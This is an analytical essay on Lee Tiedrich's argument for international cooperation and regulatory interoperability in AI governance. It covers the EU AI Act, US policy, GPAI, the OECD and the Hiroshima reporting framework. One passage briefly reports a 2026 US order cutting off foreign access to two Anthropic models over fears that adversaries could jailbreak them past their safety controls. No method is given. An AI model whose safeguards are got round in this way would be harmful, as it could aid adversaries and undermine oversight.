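# Lee Tiedrich's case for international cooperation and interoperability in AI governance

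## Who Lee Tiedrich is and which institutions her argument concerns

Lee Tiedrich is an American lawyer and electrical engineer who advises governments, international bodies and companies on AI regulation. She argues that countries will keep passing different AI laws, as they are entitled to, but should cooperate so that a company whose product meets one country's rules doesn't have to start again to meet another's. She calls this regulatory interoperability. In 2026 she made common testing central to her case, arguing that if countries measure AI systems in the same way, it matters less that the tests are compulsory in one country and voluntary in another.

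### Where she makes the case

Tiedrich has set out the argument in short pieces rather than in a book. Four of them carry most of it:

- A talk of 14 December 2024, in a transcript from the World Policy Conference (2024). Different laws are each country's "prerogative", she told the audience, but she wanted "some level of harmonization" between them. She began by saying that the views were her own and that she was not speaking for the US government or any other institution.
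- An article of 27 January 2025 on OECD.AI, the OECD's website on AI policy, which she wrote with Elena Simperl, Gefion Thuermer and Thomas Carey-Wilson. Its subject is standard contract terms for sharing data, so it concerns private agreements more than statutes.
- An interview of 11 February 2026, which appeared on 22 March as The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Across Borders*. This is her fullest comparison of European and American policy.
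- An OECD.AI article of 31 July 2026, *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, where the argument about common tests appears. The OECD attaches a disclaimer to it: the opinions are the author's and do not necessarily reflect those of the organisation or its members.

A 2026 University of Maryland news article, *UMD INFO College's Lee Tiedrich Leads Global Efforts to Shape AI Policy*, gives a shorter version of Tiedrich's argument, mostly in paraphrase. She wrote the chapter on American regulation in *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, which Rangeley and Fairfax compiled from contributions by politicians, researchers and policy analysts.

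### Career, university posts and business roles

Tiedrich earned an engineering degree from Duke in 1988 and a law degree from the University of Pennsylvania in 1991, according to Duke University. She then spent 28 years at the law firm Covington & Burling, including more than two decades as a partner. According to *Lee Tiedrich*, a profile by Analysis Group, a consulting firm she works with, she co-led Covington's global AI practice, and her clients have included organizations in health care, finance, media, defence and other sectors.

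Tiedrich has held roles at many of the institutions she writes about. She was a senior AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary technical guidance. She has consulted for the OECD and served as an expert for GPAI, an international partnership on AI, where she co-chaired work on intellectual property and on the environment. The Open Data Institute's *Lee Tiedrich*, an older profile, also lists her as a board member of CEIMIA, a centre that supports GPAI's projects, and a member of an EU working group on codes of practice for AI.

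She was also one of 24 senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. She has helped to run or advise several of the bodies she describes as useful, so she knows from experience how they work but is not a detached judge of their performance.

Tiedrich's profiles differ on which university posts she still holds. Her OECD.AI page, *Lee Tiedrich*, describes her positions at Duke, Pennsylvania and Maryland in the past tense. The heading of her Analysis Group profile calls her a faculty member at Duke and Maryland, but the text below it says that she "has held" positions there.

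The universities' own listings are better evidence. In July 2026, Duke University's profile page, *Lee J Tiedrich*, listed her as an adjunct professor in its professional engineering programmes. An apparently older Duke page lists her as an executive in residence and a distinguished faculty fellow, titles that still circulate. In August, the University of Maryland's profile page, *Lee J. Tiedrich*, listed her as a visiting professor of the practice, a fellow of the university's interdisciplinary AI institute and co-director of its technology policy hub.

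She probably still holds both posts, but Maryland's directory is not reliably up to date. It also lists her NIST role as current, although the university's October 2025 news item *New International AI Safety Update Warns of Rapidly Evolving Risks* had already described that role as a former one.

Tiedrich is the founder and chief executive of Tiedrich Global Strategies. According to Analysis Group, she helps companies, boards and investors "capture value from AI" while managing legal, regulatory and geopolitical risk. Analysis Group calls her an affiliate, while the OECD page lists her as a strategic adviser to the firm.

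On 23 April 2026, between the February interview and the July article, the advisory and public affairs company APCO (2026) announced that she had joined its International Advisory Council. In the same statement, APCO advertised its advice to clients on getting the most from their AI investments. Readers may want to weigh these roles because the July article lists lower costs for AI companies among the benefits of interoperability, and all three firms have companies among their clients.

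### Four terms

Tiedrich divides the tools of regulation into hard law and soft law. Hard law consists of binding statutes and regulations, such as the American Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent. It also requires online platforms to have a removal procedure, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

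Soft law covers standards, guidelines, codes and tools that nobody is legally bound to follow, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and handling the risks of an AI system. Tiedrich wants policymakers to use soft law alongside binding law because, as she told the Regulatory Review, it can usually adapt "more nimbly" to new developments than a statute can.

A technical standard is a published specification of how to build, measure or test something, agreed by a standards body. In October 2026, for example, the European standards bodies published one on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems.

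Standards of this kind fall between hard and soft law. Companies don't have to follow the European one, but once the EU lists such a standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the corresponding part of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. A voluntary standard can therefore determine what a binding law means in practice, which helps to explain why Tiedrich, a lawyer interested in making laws compatible, spends so much time on standards and tests.

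General-purpose AI, such as the large language model behind ChatGPT, can do many kinds of task. Narrow AI is built for one function; Tiedrich's examples include spam filters and software that screens CVs. The boundary is not sharp. She classes AlphaFold as general-purpose because it performs many functions, although it works only within the study of proteins and many researchers would call it narrow.

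### The bodies she relies on

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income members that collects evidence and agrees on policy recommendations. Like Tiedrich, the OECD uses the term "interoperability". In June 2026 it told the organisers of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance that it helps to promote the "interoperability and compatibility" of different approaches (OECD, 2026).

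The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) has 44 member countries and draws on experts from science, industry and civil society for research and practical projects. Since 2024 it and the OECD's AI work have formed a single partnership. EU documents use "GPAI" as an unrelated abbreviation for general-purpose AI.

The Hiroshima AI Process belongs to the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies. It has produced principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI, and the OECD runs a framework through which companies report on their practices.

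The safety summits are a series of international meetings on AI that began in 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where China attended alongside Western countries. That first summit led to the International AI Safety Report. Later summits took place in Paris in 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026.

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models. Britain and the United States set up the first two in 2023. Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, becoming the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. By July 2026 Tiedrich counted 11 jurisdictions with an institute or something similar.

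None of these bodies can impose a law on a member country. This fits Tiedrich's argument, which starts from each country's right to set its own rules, and it also means that everything she hopes these bodies will achieve depends on their members' consent.

### The European approach

In the February 2026 interview, Tiedrich described the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, as a tiered law. The Act bans a limited set of systems. High-risk systems carry duties before and after they reach the market. Lower-risk systems such as chatbots must let users know that they are dealing with AI, and minimal-risk systems carry no duties. General-purpose AI has separate obligations, with more for models that pose "systemic risk". The European Commission's *AI Act* gives social scoring as an example of a banned practice and CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk system.

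She saw the Act's tiers as a strength but thought the state of its implementation was a sign of weakness. The standards the Act requires were unfinished, and many businesses, including some small ones, complained that the law was too burdensome. The Commission had responded with the Digital Omnibus on AI, which in February was still a proposal to delay some provisions and streamline others.

The proposal is now law. The Commission had published it on 19 November 2025, and Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release, records. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, sets out the resulting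 schedule:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models, without fines for their providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, and enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking rules for certain content generators already on the market |
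| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

The delay covers only part of the Act. The high-risk rules for stand-alone systems, such as the CV-sorting software, had been due in August 2026 and were postponed by sixteen months. Enforcement against developers of general-purpose AI went ahead on time. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), those developers must now have documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of their training data and, for the most advanced models, measures against dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of human control.

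In the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), lawyers warned companies not to treat the amendment as a general pause. Raposo, who regards the AI Act as overregulation, found the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and concluded that the EU had only gained time.

Missing standards were one official reason for the delay. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to deliver them by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025. The bodies missed both dates. As of October 2026 they had published only the quality-management standard, and the Commission had not asked for any on general-purpose AI. Tiedrich told the University of Maryland that a law helps less "when nobody knows what to do to implement it", which describes this situation well.

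### The American approach

Tiedrich placed the United States among the more deregulatory countries in her 2024 talk, when President Biden's executive order on AI was still in force, and said people would have to wait to see what President Trump decided. By February 2026 she could describe the Trump administration's approach. It wanted a "minimally burdensome" framework, a phrase that also appears in an executive order of December 2025, and it wrote in its AI Action Plan of winning an AI race. In practice this meant removing federal rules, speeding up permits for data centres and power plants, promoting exports of American AI, and trying to limit state regulation, partly through the courts. She also pointed out that the same policies called for an "AI evaluation ecosystem", so even the deregulatory side had committed to testing.

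That commitment has since grown. In May 2026 an NPR reporter said on the public radio station WLRN (2026) that until a few weeks earlier the administration had largely opposed even talking about AI safety. In June Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary framework for the government to test some of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. By then CAISI had announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, alongside its arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies take part by choice, so the contrast with Europe remains, but it is narrower than the one Tiedrich drew in February.

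As of June 2026, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law and state AI laws remained in effect, according to Legal 500 (2026), a legal directory. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a draft from the same month would have overridden those state laws for three years. By September, members had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026).

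ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026) reported that states were increasingly legislating on AI, six months after the president had warned them not to. A company that sells CV-sorting software in both the EU and the United States will have to meet the EU's high-risk rules from December 2027, while in the United States it must comply with anti-discrimination law and any AI laws its customers' states have passed.

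## What she means by interoperability and why she wants it

Countries can achieve regulatory interoperability with different rules. For example, a European statute with fines and an American voluntary guide would be interoperable if a company could use most of the same evidence to satisfy both.

Interoperability is commonly explained with one of two comparisons. At the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, a session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, a facilitator from the UN's intellectual property agency compared it to electrical plugs. Countries have different sockets and voltages, but adapters and common standards let a laptop work abroad. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) used the shipping container. Countries can drive on different sides of the road, set their own speed limits and decide what a container may hold, as long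 as their containers fit everyone else's ships and trucks. The container comparison is more useful because it distinguishes what countries must standardize from what they can decide for themselves.

Writers on AI governance use "harmonisation" and "interoperability" loosely. Faveri and colleagues treat them as effectively the same idea. In *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance*, a 2025 United Nations University report, Chin, Raho and colleagues call legal interoperability a "third way" between fragmentation and harmonisation, but they also list harmonisation among its main mechanisms.

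### One hiring tool in three places

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and its customers are employers in Paris, New York and Singapore.

In the EU, the hiring tool will count as high-risk from December 2027. According to Etemad's (2026) summary in *SCITUS*, it will need a conformity assessment (a check against the AI Act's requirements), technical documentation, human oversight and adequate accuracy. The vendor can do the assessment itself, so Faveri and colleagues' statement that the EU demands third-party assessment of high-risk systems is too broad for hiring tools. In New York City, a 2021 law bars employers from using such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Singapore has relied mainly on voluntary guidance for AI, so the vendor's binding duties there come mostly from general employment and privacy law.

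The EU self-assessment won't satisfy New York, which wants an outsider to do the work. The New York audit covers only bias, so most of the European file remains to be written. Governments could deal with this in several ways:

| Arrangement | What the governments do | What it means for the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Complete harmonisation | Adopt one identical rule | One set of duties everywhere |
| Partial harmonisation | Agree on some content, such as how to measure bias, and differ on the rest | The same bias test everywhere, but other duties still vary |
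| Mutual recognition | Keep their own rules but accept one another's approvals | Approval in Singapore is enough to sell in Paris |
| Regulatory interoperability | Keep their own rules and make them fit together | The New York audit goes into the European file, and the vendor adds what is missing |
| Technical interoperability | Nothing, or encourage common data formats | The tool can read applications from any employer's software |

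The legal arrangements overlap because regulatory interoperability is a result that governments can reach through partial harmonisation, mutual recognition or both. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) includes both aligned definitions and mutual recognition under policy interoperability.

Technical interoperability is a separate matter. *Closing the Gaps in AI Interoperability* (Faveri et al., 2025) gives the example of Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect an AI system to outside tools and databases. A hiring tool could use the protocol to exchange data with personnel systems worldwide and still be illegal to use in New York.

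### How her wording changed

In December 2024 Tiedrich told the World Policy Conference that countries need laws that "fit their cultures and societies", but that she wanted "some level of harmonization". In February 2026 she told The Regulatory Review that the variety of national responses made cooperation more necessary. She said cooperation should aim for "sufficient regulatory interoperability" for companies to offer responsible AI in more than one country.

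The later phrase suits her view better, because she had already accepted in 2024 that the rules would differ. Harmonisation describes how similar the rules are, while interoperability describes what a company can do under them. The change in wording is not good evidence that she changed her mind, since one phrase comes from a short conference talk and the other from an interview, and she defines neither.

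She returned to harmonisation in her July 2026 article, *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*. She wants standardised tests "with little variation across regions", with each country deciding whether to make them compulsory. In the table's terms, she would partially harmonise the measurements to make the laws interoperable. She doesn't ask for mutual recognition in the talk, the interview or the July article.

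### The argument, premise by premise

Tiedrich doesn't set her case out formally. Put in order, it runs roughly as follows:

1. AI can bring large benefits and cause large harms.
2. AI products and services cross borders.
3. Countries may rightly choose laws that fit their own societies.
4. Where those laws differ and nothing connects them, compliance costs more and people find it harder to enforce their rights.
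5. Governments should therefore cooperate to connect their rules.

Few people dispute the first premise, that AI has both benefits and harms. The benefits are a reason for countries to let AI products in, and the harms are a reason to keep some of them out. Tiedrich's answer is that only responsible products should move between countries. Somebody still has to decide which products are responsible, and much of the disagreement between governments is about that decision.

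The second premise is plainly true of software that runs in a data centre and reaches customers over the internet. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* suggests giving it less weight, because AI governance will emerge where people use the technology, in banks, laboratories, hospitals and city governments. On this view, incompatible rules are "not a failure", and the companies that learn to navigate them will shape AI's future.

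The article isn't a reply to Tiedrich, and its position has a lot in common with hers, including the assumption that the differences will last. They disagree about whether governments should do anything about them. The best answer on her behalf is that dealing with many sets of rules takes lawyers and staff that start-ups, unlike large companies, often can't afford.

Tiedrich says little about the third premise beyond calling different national laws a "prerogative". Many countries have less choice than that word implies. At the UN session, the Costa Rican co-chair said that in 2025 American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, warned that states with little regulatory capacity may have to copy dominant frameworks that don't suit them, or risk exclusion from trade and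 investment.

That is a reason to prefer interoperability to a single world rule, because those states would probably have little say in writing the rule. It is harder to decide whether the prerogative covers a country whose lax oversight causes harm abroad. Respect for that country's choices can't settle this, because the people harmed had no part in them.

The fourth premise is an empirical claim, and Tiedrich's stated evidence for it concerns the United States. She told The Regulatory Review that the lack of uniformity among state laws can make it harder to enforce rights across jurisdictions, and that it raises the cost and complexity of compliance. Applying this to countries is an inference. It seems safe for enforcement, because American states generally have to honour one another's court judgments and countries don't. Her closest international claim about cost is in the July article,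 where she writes that standardised evaluations "could" help companies reduce costs and operate across borders more easily.

Evidence that different rules are expensive also doesn't favour interoperability over uniformity, because the obvious remedy is to have one rule. The Trump administration drew much the same lesson from the state laws, and Tiedrich herself says that the cost of complying with them motivated its efforts to limit them. Her case for interoperability over uniformity therefore depends on the third premise, though she gives it only a few words.

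### What is known about the cost of fragmentation

CEIMIA's *Policy Brief* (2026), a short companion to the report by Faveri and colleagues, lists four harms:

- Companies and public bodies don't know which standards or rules to follow.
- Small firms face high barriers to entry, and multinationals struggle to offer their products worldwide.
- Companies can shop for the easiest regulator, and the largest can strengthen their position by building compliance systems of their own.
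- Standards may drift so far apart that reconciling them later is expensive or even impossible.

CEIMIA does not quantify any of these. Its agreement with Tiedrich is not independent support, because the Open Data Institute lists her as a member of CEIMIA's board. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, paid for the full report.

In the full report, Faveri and colleagues quote a 2023 finding by the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum that effective digital trade rules increase digital trade by between 11% and 44% in successive years. Earlier in 2025, in *The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability*, they had presented the same range as the annual boost that interoperable frameworks could give to cross-border AI services. But the finding as they quote it concerns digital trade in general and doesn't mention AI, so it isn't an estimate of what AI interoperability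 is worth.

One of their examples has a similar weakness. They write that a health-care algorithm that complies with the EU's strict data rules may violate American state laws that permit broader collection of biometric data, but a law that permits broader collection doesn't require it. When one country is merely stricter than another, a company can often build to the stricter rule and sell in both places, at some cost. It can't comply with both countries' laws only if one requires what the other prohibits, which is less common than the word "fragmentation" implies.

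Chin and colleagues compared China, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom in three fields: autonomous vehicles, education and cross-border data flows. They found that fragmented regulation, a lack of global coordination and poorer countries' limited say in defining interoperability were holding it back. They point out that shared vocabulary is of limited help because even "privacy" and "security" have no universally accepted definitions. Their recommendations include a global benchmark for AI safety and more standardised liability rules for autonomous vehicles. The executive summary doesn't estimate what fragmentation costs. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, funded the work.

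The most specific figures come from within a single country, Canada. Etemad writes that Canadian organisations report spending 12 to 16 weeks on separate assessments for each jurisdiction and producing three to five disconnected sets of documents. His company promotes a framework for combining those assessments, so it benefits if the problem looks large. Naglie (2026), in *Canada's AI Coordination Gap*, makes a similar complaint without numbers, writing that Canadian firms, especially small ones, have to build to several specifications to reach what is economically one market. He recommends "interoperability, not necessarily uniformity".

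Syed Ahmed of Infosys, a global technology services company, gave the UN session an example that does cross borders. Infosys had tried to build an AI model that would match the requirements of one set of rules to those of another, and found it much harder than expected. One obstacle was that "transparency" had different meanings. In the international standard he had in mind, it means that a company can explain its model, while under the EU's AI Act it means that the company can produce evidence such as system logs. The intention is much the same, but a company could meet one requirement in full and still have done little of what the other requires. Ahmed concluded that the matching has to go two or three levels down, to the individual controls that each rule requires.

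Together, these findings are decent evidence that unconnected rules create extra work, which is hardest on small firms. The cost of that work across borders is still unknown, as is how much of it interoperability would save.

### How much is sufficient

Tiedrich's standard is "sufficient" interoperability, but she doesn't say how to recognise it. Without a threshold, a government could call almost any degree of cooperation sufficient.

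Costa Rica's co-chair gave the UN session a more definite proposal, which she called "minimal viable interoperability". Before the next dialogue in 2027, countries would work on shared terminology, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reporting and ways to evaluate AI in many languages. Mutual recognition of tests, audits and certificates would come later. The proposal is a list of tasks, though, and a country could complete all of them and still make the vendor of the hiring tool repeat its work.

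A better test might be how much work the vendor has to repeat. The rules are interoperable in the sense Tiedrich seems to intend if the vendor can reuse its bias measurements and most of its documents in Paris and New York, and each authority decides for itself whether the results are good enough. The threshold would have to vary with the product, since few people would mind if a spam filter needed less scrutiny abroad than a tool that decides who gets a job interview.

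### Easier trade and weaker rules

Cheaper compliance doesn't make a product safer. If the hiring tool discriminates against older applicants, interoperable rules could bring it to more employers sooner. Tiedrich would presumably respond by pointing to testing. According to the University of Maryland, she compares AI governance to US drug regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), arguing that people trust prescription drugs because there is a system of testing, review and oversight, even if they don't understand the science.

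The comparison only partly supports her case, because the FDA can keep a drug off the market, which a voluntary test can't do. Still, duplicate paperwork doesn't make anyone safer, and a company that fills in one form instead of three could use the time saved to look for faults. Some kinds of interoperability would also reduce risk directly. For example, if regulators in Paris and New York described incidents the same way, each could act on faults the other had found.

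Another worry is that linking countries' rules will lower them all to the level of the weakest. Under mutual recognition, for example, a vendor could get approval in the country with the loosest requirements and then sell in every other participating country. Faveri and colleagues also reported an expectation that the Trump administration would use its leverage to press trading partners to accept low regulatory requirements for digital trade.

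Gill argued the opposite at the UN session, saying that fragmentation lets developers move to places with weaker oversight. Both arguments can be right, because a company can exploit a gap between two countries' rules when nothing connects them, and it can also exploit a connection that obliges the stricter country to accept the laxer one's decisions. The best protection is for countries to accept one another's test results but make their own decisions about approval. A French regulator could trust a Singaporean laboratory's figures on the hiring tool and still ban the tool for failing the European limit. Tiedrich's July proposal is compatible with this, since she would standardise the tests and let each country decide their legal force. Companies would save less money than under full mutual recognition, because they would still need several approvals.

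### When a government cuts off access

An episode in June 2026 is a harder test of the argument. Tiedrich hasn't proposed it as a test, and her July article doesn't mention it.

On 12 June the Trump administration ordered the American AI company Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two newly released models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including some Anthropic employees. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. According to Bracy, in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, officials feared that adversaries could get around the models' safety controls, or "jailbreak" them. Anthropic replied that the government was reacting to one narrow potential jailbreak and that less capable models could do similar things. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked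 the White House to lift the restrictions.

Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said that British researchers had been studying the most advanced model, companies had been testing it and hospitals had been piloting it until a foreign government switched it off. In *Anthropic incident leaves confusion about Trump administration's AI regulation*, Shivaram reported that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called the episode a warning about relying too heavily on certain models. She also reported doubts about whether the Trump administration had the legal authority to act as it did.

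The administration lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 had been unavailable for 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). By then, Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

The hospitals would have lost the model even if British and American rules had matched perfectly. Interoperability removes obstacles in the country that receives a product, but it does not require the supplier's government to let the product leave. Tiedrich wants AI products to "flow across borders", but the most advanced models can do so only with the consent of the few governments whose companies make them.

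Interoperable rules would still make it easier to change suppliers. A hospital could switch more quickly to a French or Korean model if Britain already accepted that model's documents and test results. An agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is might also have given Anthropic and the White House something more concrete to argue about, and allied governments a way to check the claim, although a government acting on national security grounds does not have to accept anyone's test.

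The political reaction may still work against her. In February Tiedrich observed that many countries were embracing "AI sovereignty" to avoid relying too much on foreign technology. The June order strengthened European calls for AI sovereignty, and a government that fears another shutdown has reason to favour domestic suppliers over rules that make foreign ones easier to use.

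## Working through GPAI and the OECD

Tiedrich expects international bodies to do much of the work of connecting national rules. In December 2024 she told the World Policy Conference that they were already playing "a really important role", and named the G7, the OECD, the safety summits and several parts of the UN. Since these bodies can't pass statutes, most of what they produce is soft law, which she values for its speed. A committee can revise a shared guideline without waiting for twenty legislatures to amend their own statutes.

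She also thinks that rules have to work for the engineers and companies that apply them. She told The Regulatory Review that technical experts often approach a problem differently from lawyers and may use different words for the same thing. Infosys's trouble with the two meanings of "transparency" is this kind of problem. She proposes a multistakeholder process in which companies, academics and civil society help governments write the rules. In *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, she recommends the same process for designing AI tests.

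### How GPAI became part of the OECD's work

GPAI grew out of the G7, whose technology ministers proposed international governance of AI at a meeting in Japan in 2016. Canada and France then pushed for an expert panel modelled on the UN's climate science panel. According to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), the United States stayed out at first, then joined in 2020, partly to shape the new body and build a coalition that would isolate China. The Trump administration wanted no association with the climate panel, so the International Panel on AI became the Global Partnership on AI.

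GPAI launched in 2020 with 15 members and had 29 four years later. Brookings counts that growth as its clearest success and describes three weaknesses:

- Centres in Montreal and Paris ran the substantive work, so other members felt little ownership of it.
- Founders had told prospective members to expect minimal or voluntary contributions. Money was uncertain and staff turnover was high.
- Experts thought they were there to recommend policy, while the United States and some large European countries wanted them to build practical tools for policies that governments had already agreed.

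The result was frustration and "a dearth of useful outputs". Meanwhile the OECD was defining AI, developing a way to classify AI systems and running a project to track AI incidents.

The OECD announced the merger in July 2024. Under its terms, GPAI and OECD countries take part on an equal footing, a secretariat at the OECD supports them, and new countries can join if all existing members agree (OECD, 2024). The partnership kept the GPAI name and draws on more than 400 experts, according to the OECD.

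### The standard-contract project

Tiedrich's clearest example of what such a body can do is a GPAI project on sharing data and AI models. GPAI's intellectual property committee, which she co-chaired, began the project in 2021 by interviewing people who wanted to share data and finding out what contracts they used. Tiedrich and Avdulla explain in *How can standard contract terms advance responsible AI data and model sharing* that many of them found sharing hard because laws differed or were unclear, technical and contractual tools were lacking, and nobody knew how to value the data. GPAI concluded in its *Intellectual Property Expert Preliminary Report on Data and AI Model Licensing* (2022) that standard agreements could increase legal certainty and make contracts cheaper to negotiate.

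In 2023 the committee held two workshops, at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich and at Duke's premises in Washington. Lawyers, economists and engineers took part, along with people from companies, governments, civil society, the World Bank and the UN's intellectual property agency. They generally agreed that common definitions would help and that many kinds of people needed to be involved in the drafting. They also thought that harmonising national laws further would make sharing easier, so they didn't see contracts as a full substitute for it.

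Tiedrich and her co-authors returned to the subject in January 2025 with an OECD article, *How might standard contract terms help unlock responsible AI data sharing?* It summarises a study by the Open Data Institute and Duke, which used 15 interviews and an online survey across eight jurisdictions. The article recommends a small set of ready-made licences, like the Creative Commons licences that authors use to let others copy their work.

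Suppose a charity in Kenya wants to train a drought-prediction model on farm records that a French company holds. The two sides would have to settle several questions that existing licences handle badly:

| Question for the charity | Problem with existing licences | What a standard licence could do |
|---|---|---|
| Can it charge farmers a small fee? | They often limit use to "non-commercial" purposes without defining the term | Define it |
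| Must every forecast credit the company? | Attribution clauses don't suit models whose output doesn't reproduce the data | Write a rule for AI, perhaps with automatic attribution |
| Who owns the model, and who is liable if it fails? | They leave these rights and duties unclear | Offer a choice of ready-made clauses |
| Which country's legal requirements apply? | The parties draft special terms each time | Keep the core terms and add clauses for local law |

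The last row shows how the project relates to regulatory interoperability. France and Kenya keep their own privacy laws, and the parties add the clauses each law requires to a contract whose other terms are already familiar. The parties don't have to renegotiate the definition of "non-commercial". This saving matters most to the charity, since a large company could afford the negotiation anyway.

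However, a contract can't authorise what a statute forbids. In her March 2024 OECD article, *The AI data scraping challenge*, Tiedrich cites standard contractual clauses as a successful precedent because companies use them to move personal data between countries with different privacy laws. But those clauses owe much of their success to EU privacy law, which recognises the European Commission's clauses as a legal basis for sending data abroad and so gives companies a strong reason to use them. Licences for AI data have no comparable legal backing.

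There is little sign that the GPAI project's work has been adopted. Its 2022 report found no widely accepted standard terms for sharing AI data. The later study reached the same conclusion, according to MLCommons, the AI industry and research association that funded it. Tiedrich and Avdulla had announced plans for an "incubator" in 2024, where participants would comment on one another's draft clauses, but the January 2025 article doesn't mention it.

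The European Commission has since published non-binding model terms for data sharing, as the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner reported in *EU Data Act* (2025), and E+H's *UN Model Clauses on Data Contracts* describes a later UN set. These efforts suggest that the committee identified a real need, but they don't show that anyone adopted its work. In 2026 the OECD's *Rethinking AI data* still described usable data as scarce, with large volumes locked in private databases. It introduced another GPAI-associated report, based on 25 interviews and two workshops.

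### When nobody asked for permission

Data scraping, the automated collection of material from other people's websites, is a harder case because the collector often has no agreement with the owner. Tiedrich's 2024 article describes how widely the law varied. The EU's AI Act would require developers of general-purpose AI to comply with EU copyright law, China required appropriate sourcing of training data, and Japan, Israel and Singapore were more permissive.

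She proposed combining laws with codes of conduct, standard contracts, technical tools and education. A January 2025 GPAI report developed the voluntary parts of that plan, and APCO Worldwide names her as the report's lead author. According to the OECD's *Artificial intelligence and intellectual property*, the report's proposed code would define common terms and might include a registry to monitor who follows it. Standard tools could control access to data or pay its owners directly.

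These measures could make a licence easier to buy, but they give a developer little reason to buy one where the law already lets it take the data for free. Voluntary efforts can also fail. Tiedrich's own article describes how Britain convened a working group to write a code on copyright and AI, and its members failed to agree. Standard terms work best when both sides already want a deal, but in scraping disputes the two sides often disagree about whether the developer needs one.

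### AI and the environment

Tiedrich also co-chaired GPAI's committee on AI and the environment. She told the World Policy Conference that its reports covered how AI could help with climate change and biodiversity loss, for example by improving electricity grids and farming. But AI systems also use a lot of energy, and she called for "better measurement techniques" to capture both the benefits and the impacts. Without them, a government can't tell whether an AI system that manages a power grid saves more energy than it uses. Her interest in common measurement therefore predates her July 2026 article on testing.

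### The Hiroshima code and its reports

The G7's Hiroshima AI Process offers better evidence about soft law, because companies have used it. It began under Japan's presidency in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the G7 based its code of conduct on voluntary commitments the White House had obtained from leading AI developers.

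The code lists 11 actions for companies to take. In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD for a way to monitor how companies applied it, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD launched a questionnaire for this purpose in February 2025, and anyone can read the results online.

Companies describe how they identify and manage risks, protect information, handle incidents and label AI-generated content. They also report on their transparency, research and work on wider human interests. A second version, released in May 2026, combines tick-box answers with written explanations, which makes companies easier to compare. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* draws on reports from 31 organisations, submitted between June and September 2026. Of these, 26 built or deployed AI agents, systems that can take actions on a user's behalf. Twenty of those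 26 described specific ways of identifying agents' risks, but only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools and data that an agent can reach.

Participation is growing slowly. The OECD's public list has 25 reports from 2025 and 35 under the new version by 19 November 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and a Korean preparatory school reported in both years. Meta, xAI and Chinese organisations are absent. At the May launch, the OECD (2026) said more than 50 organisations had pledged to report, but only about 20 of them were on the list by mid-November. Mistral, Amazon and SoftBank were among those missing. They may still report, since the OECD accepts submissions at any time. Reports that arrive by 15 January 2027 will inform its next analysis, according to its *Inside AI risk management*.

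A company that doesn't report faces no penalty under the framework. The OECD doesn't verify the reports, and it states that taking part does not certify compliance with the code. A false report could still cause legal trouble under ordinary consumer or securities law in countries that punish misleading public statements.

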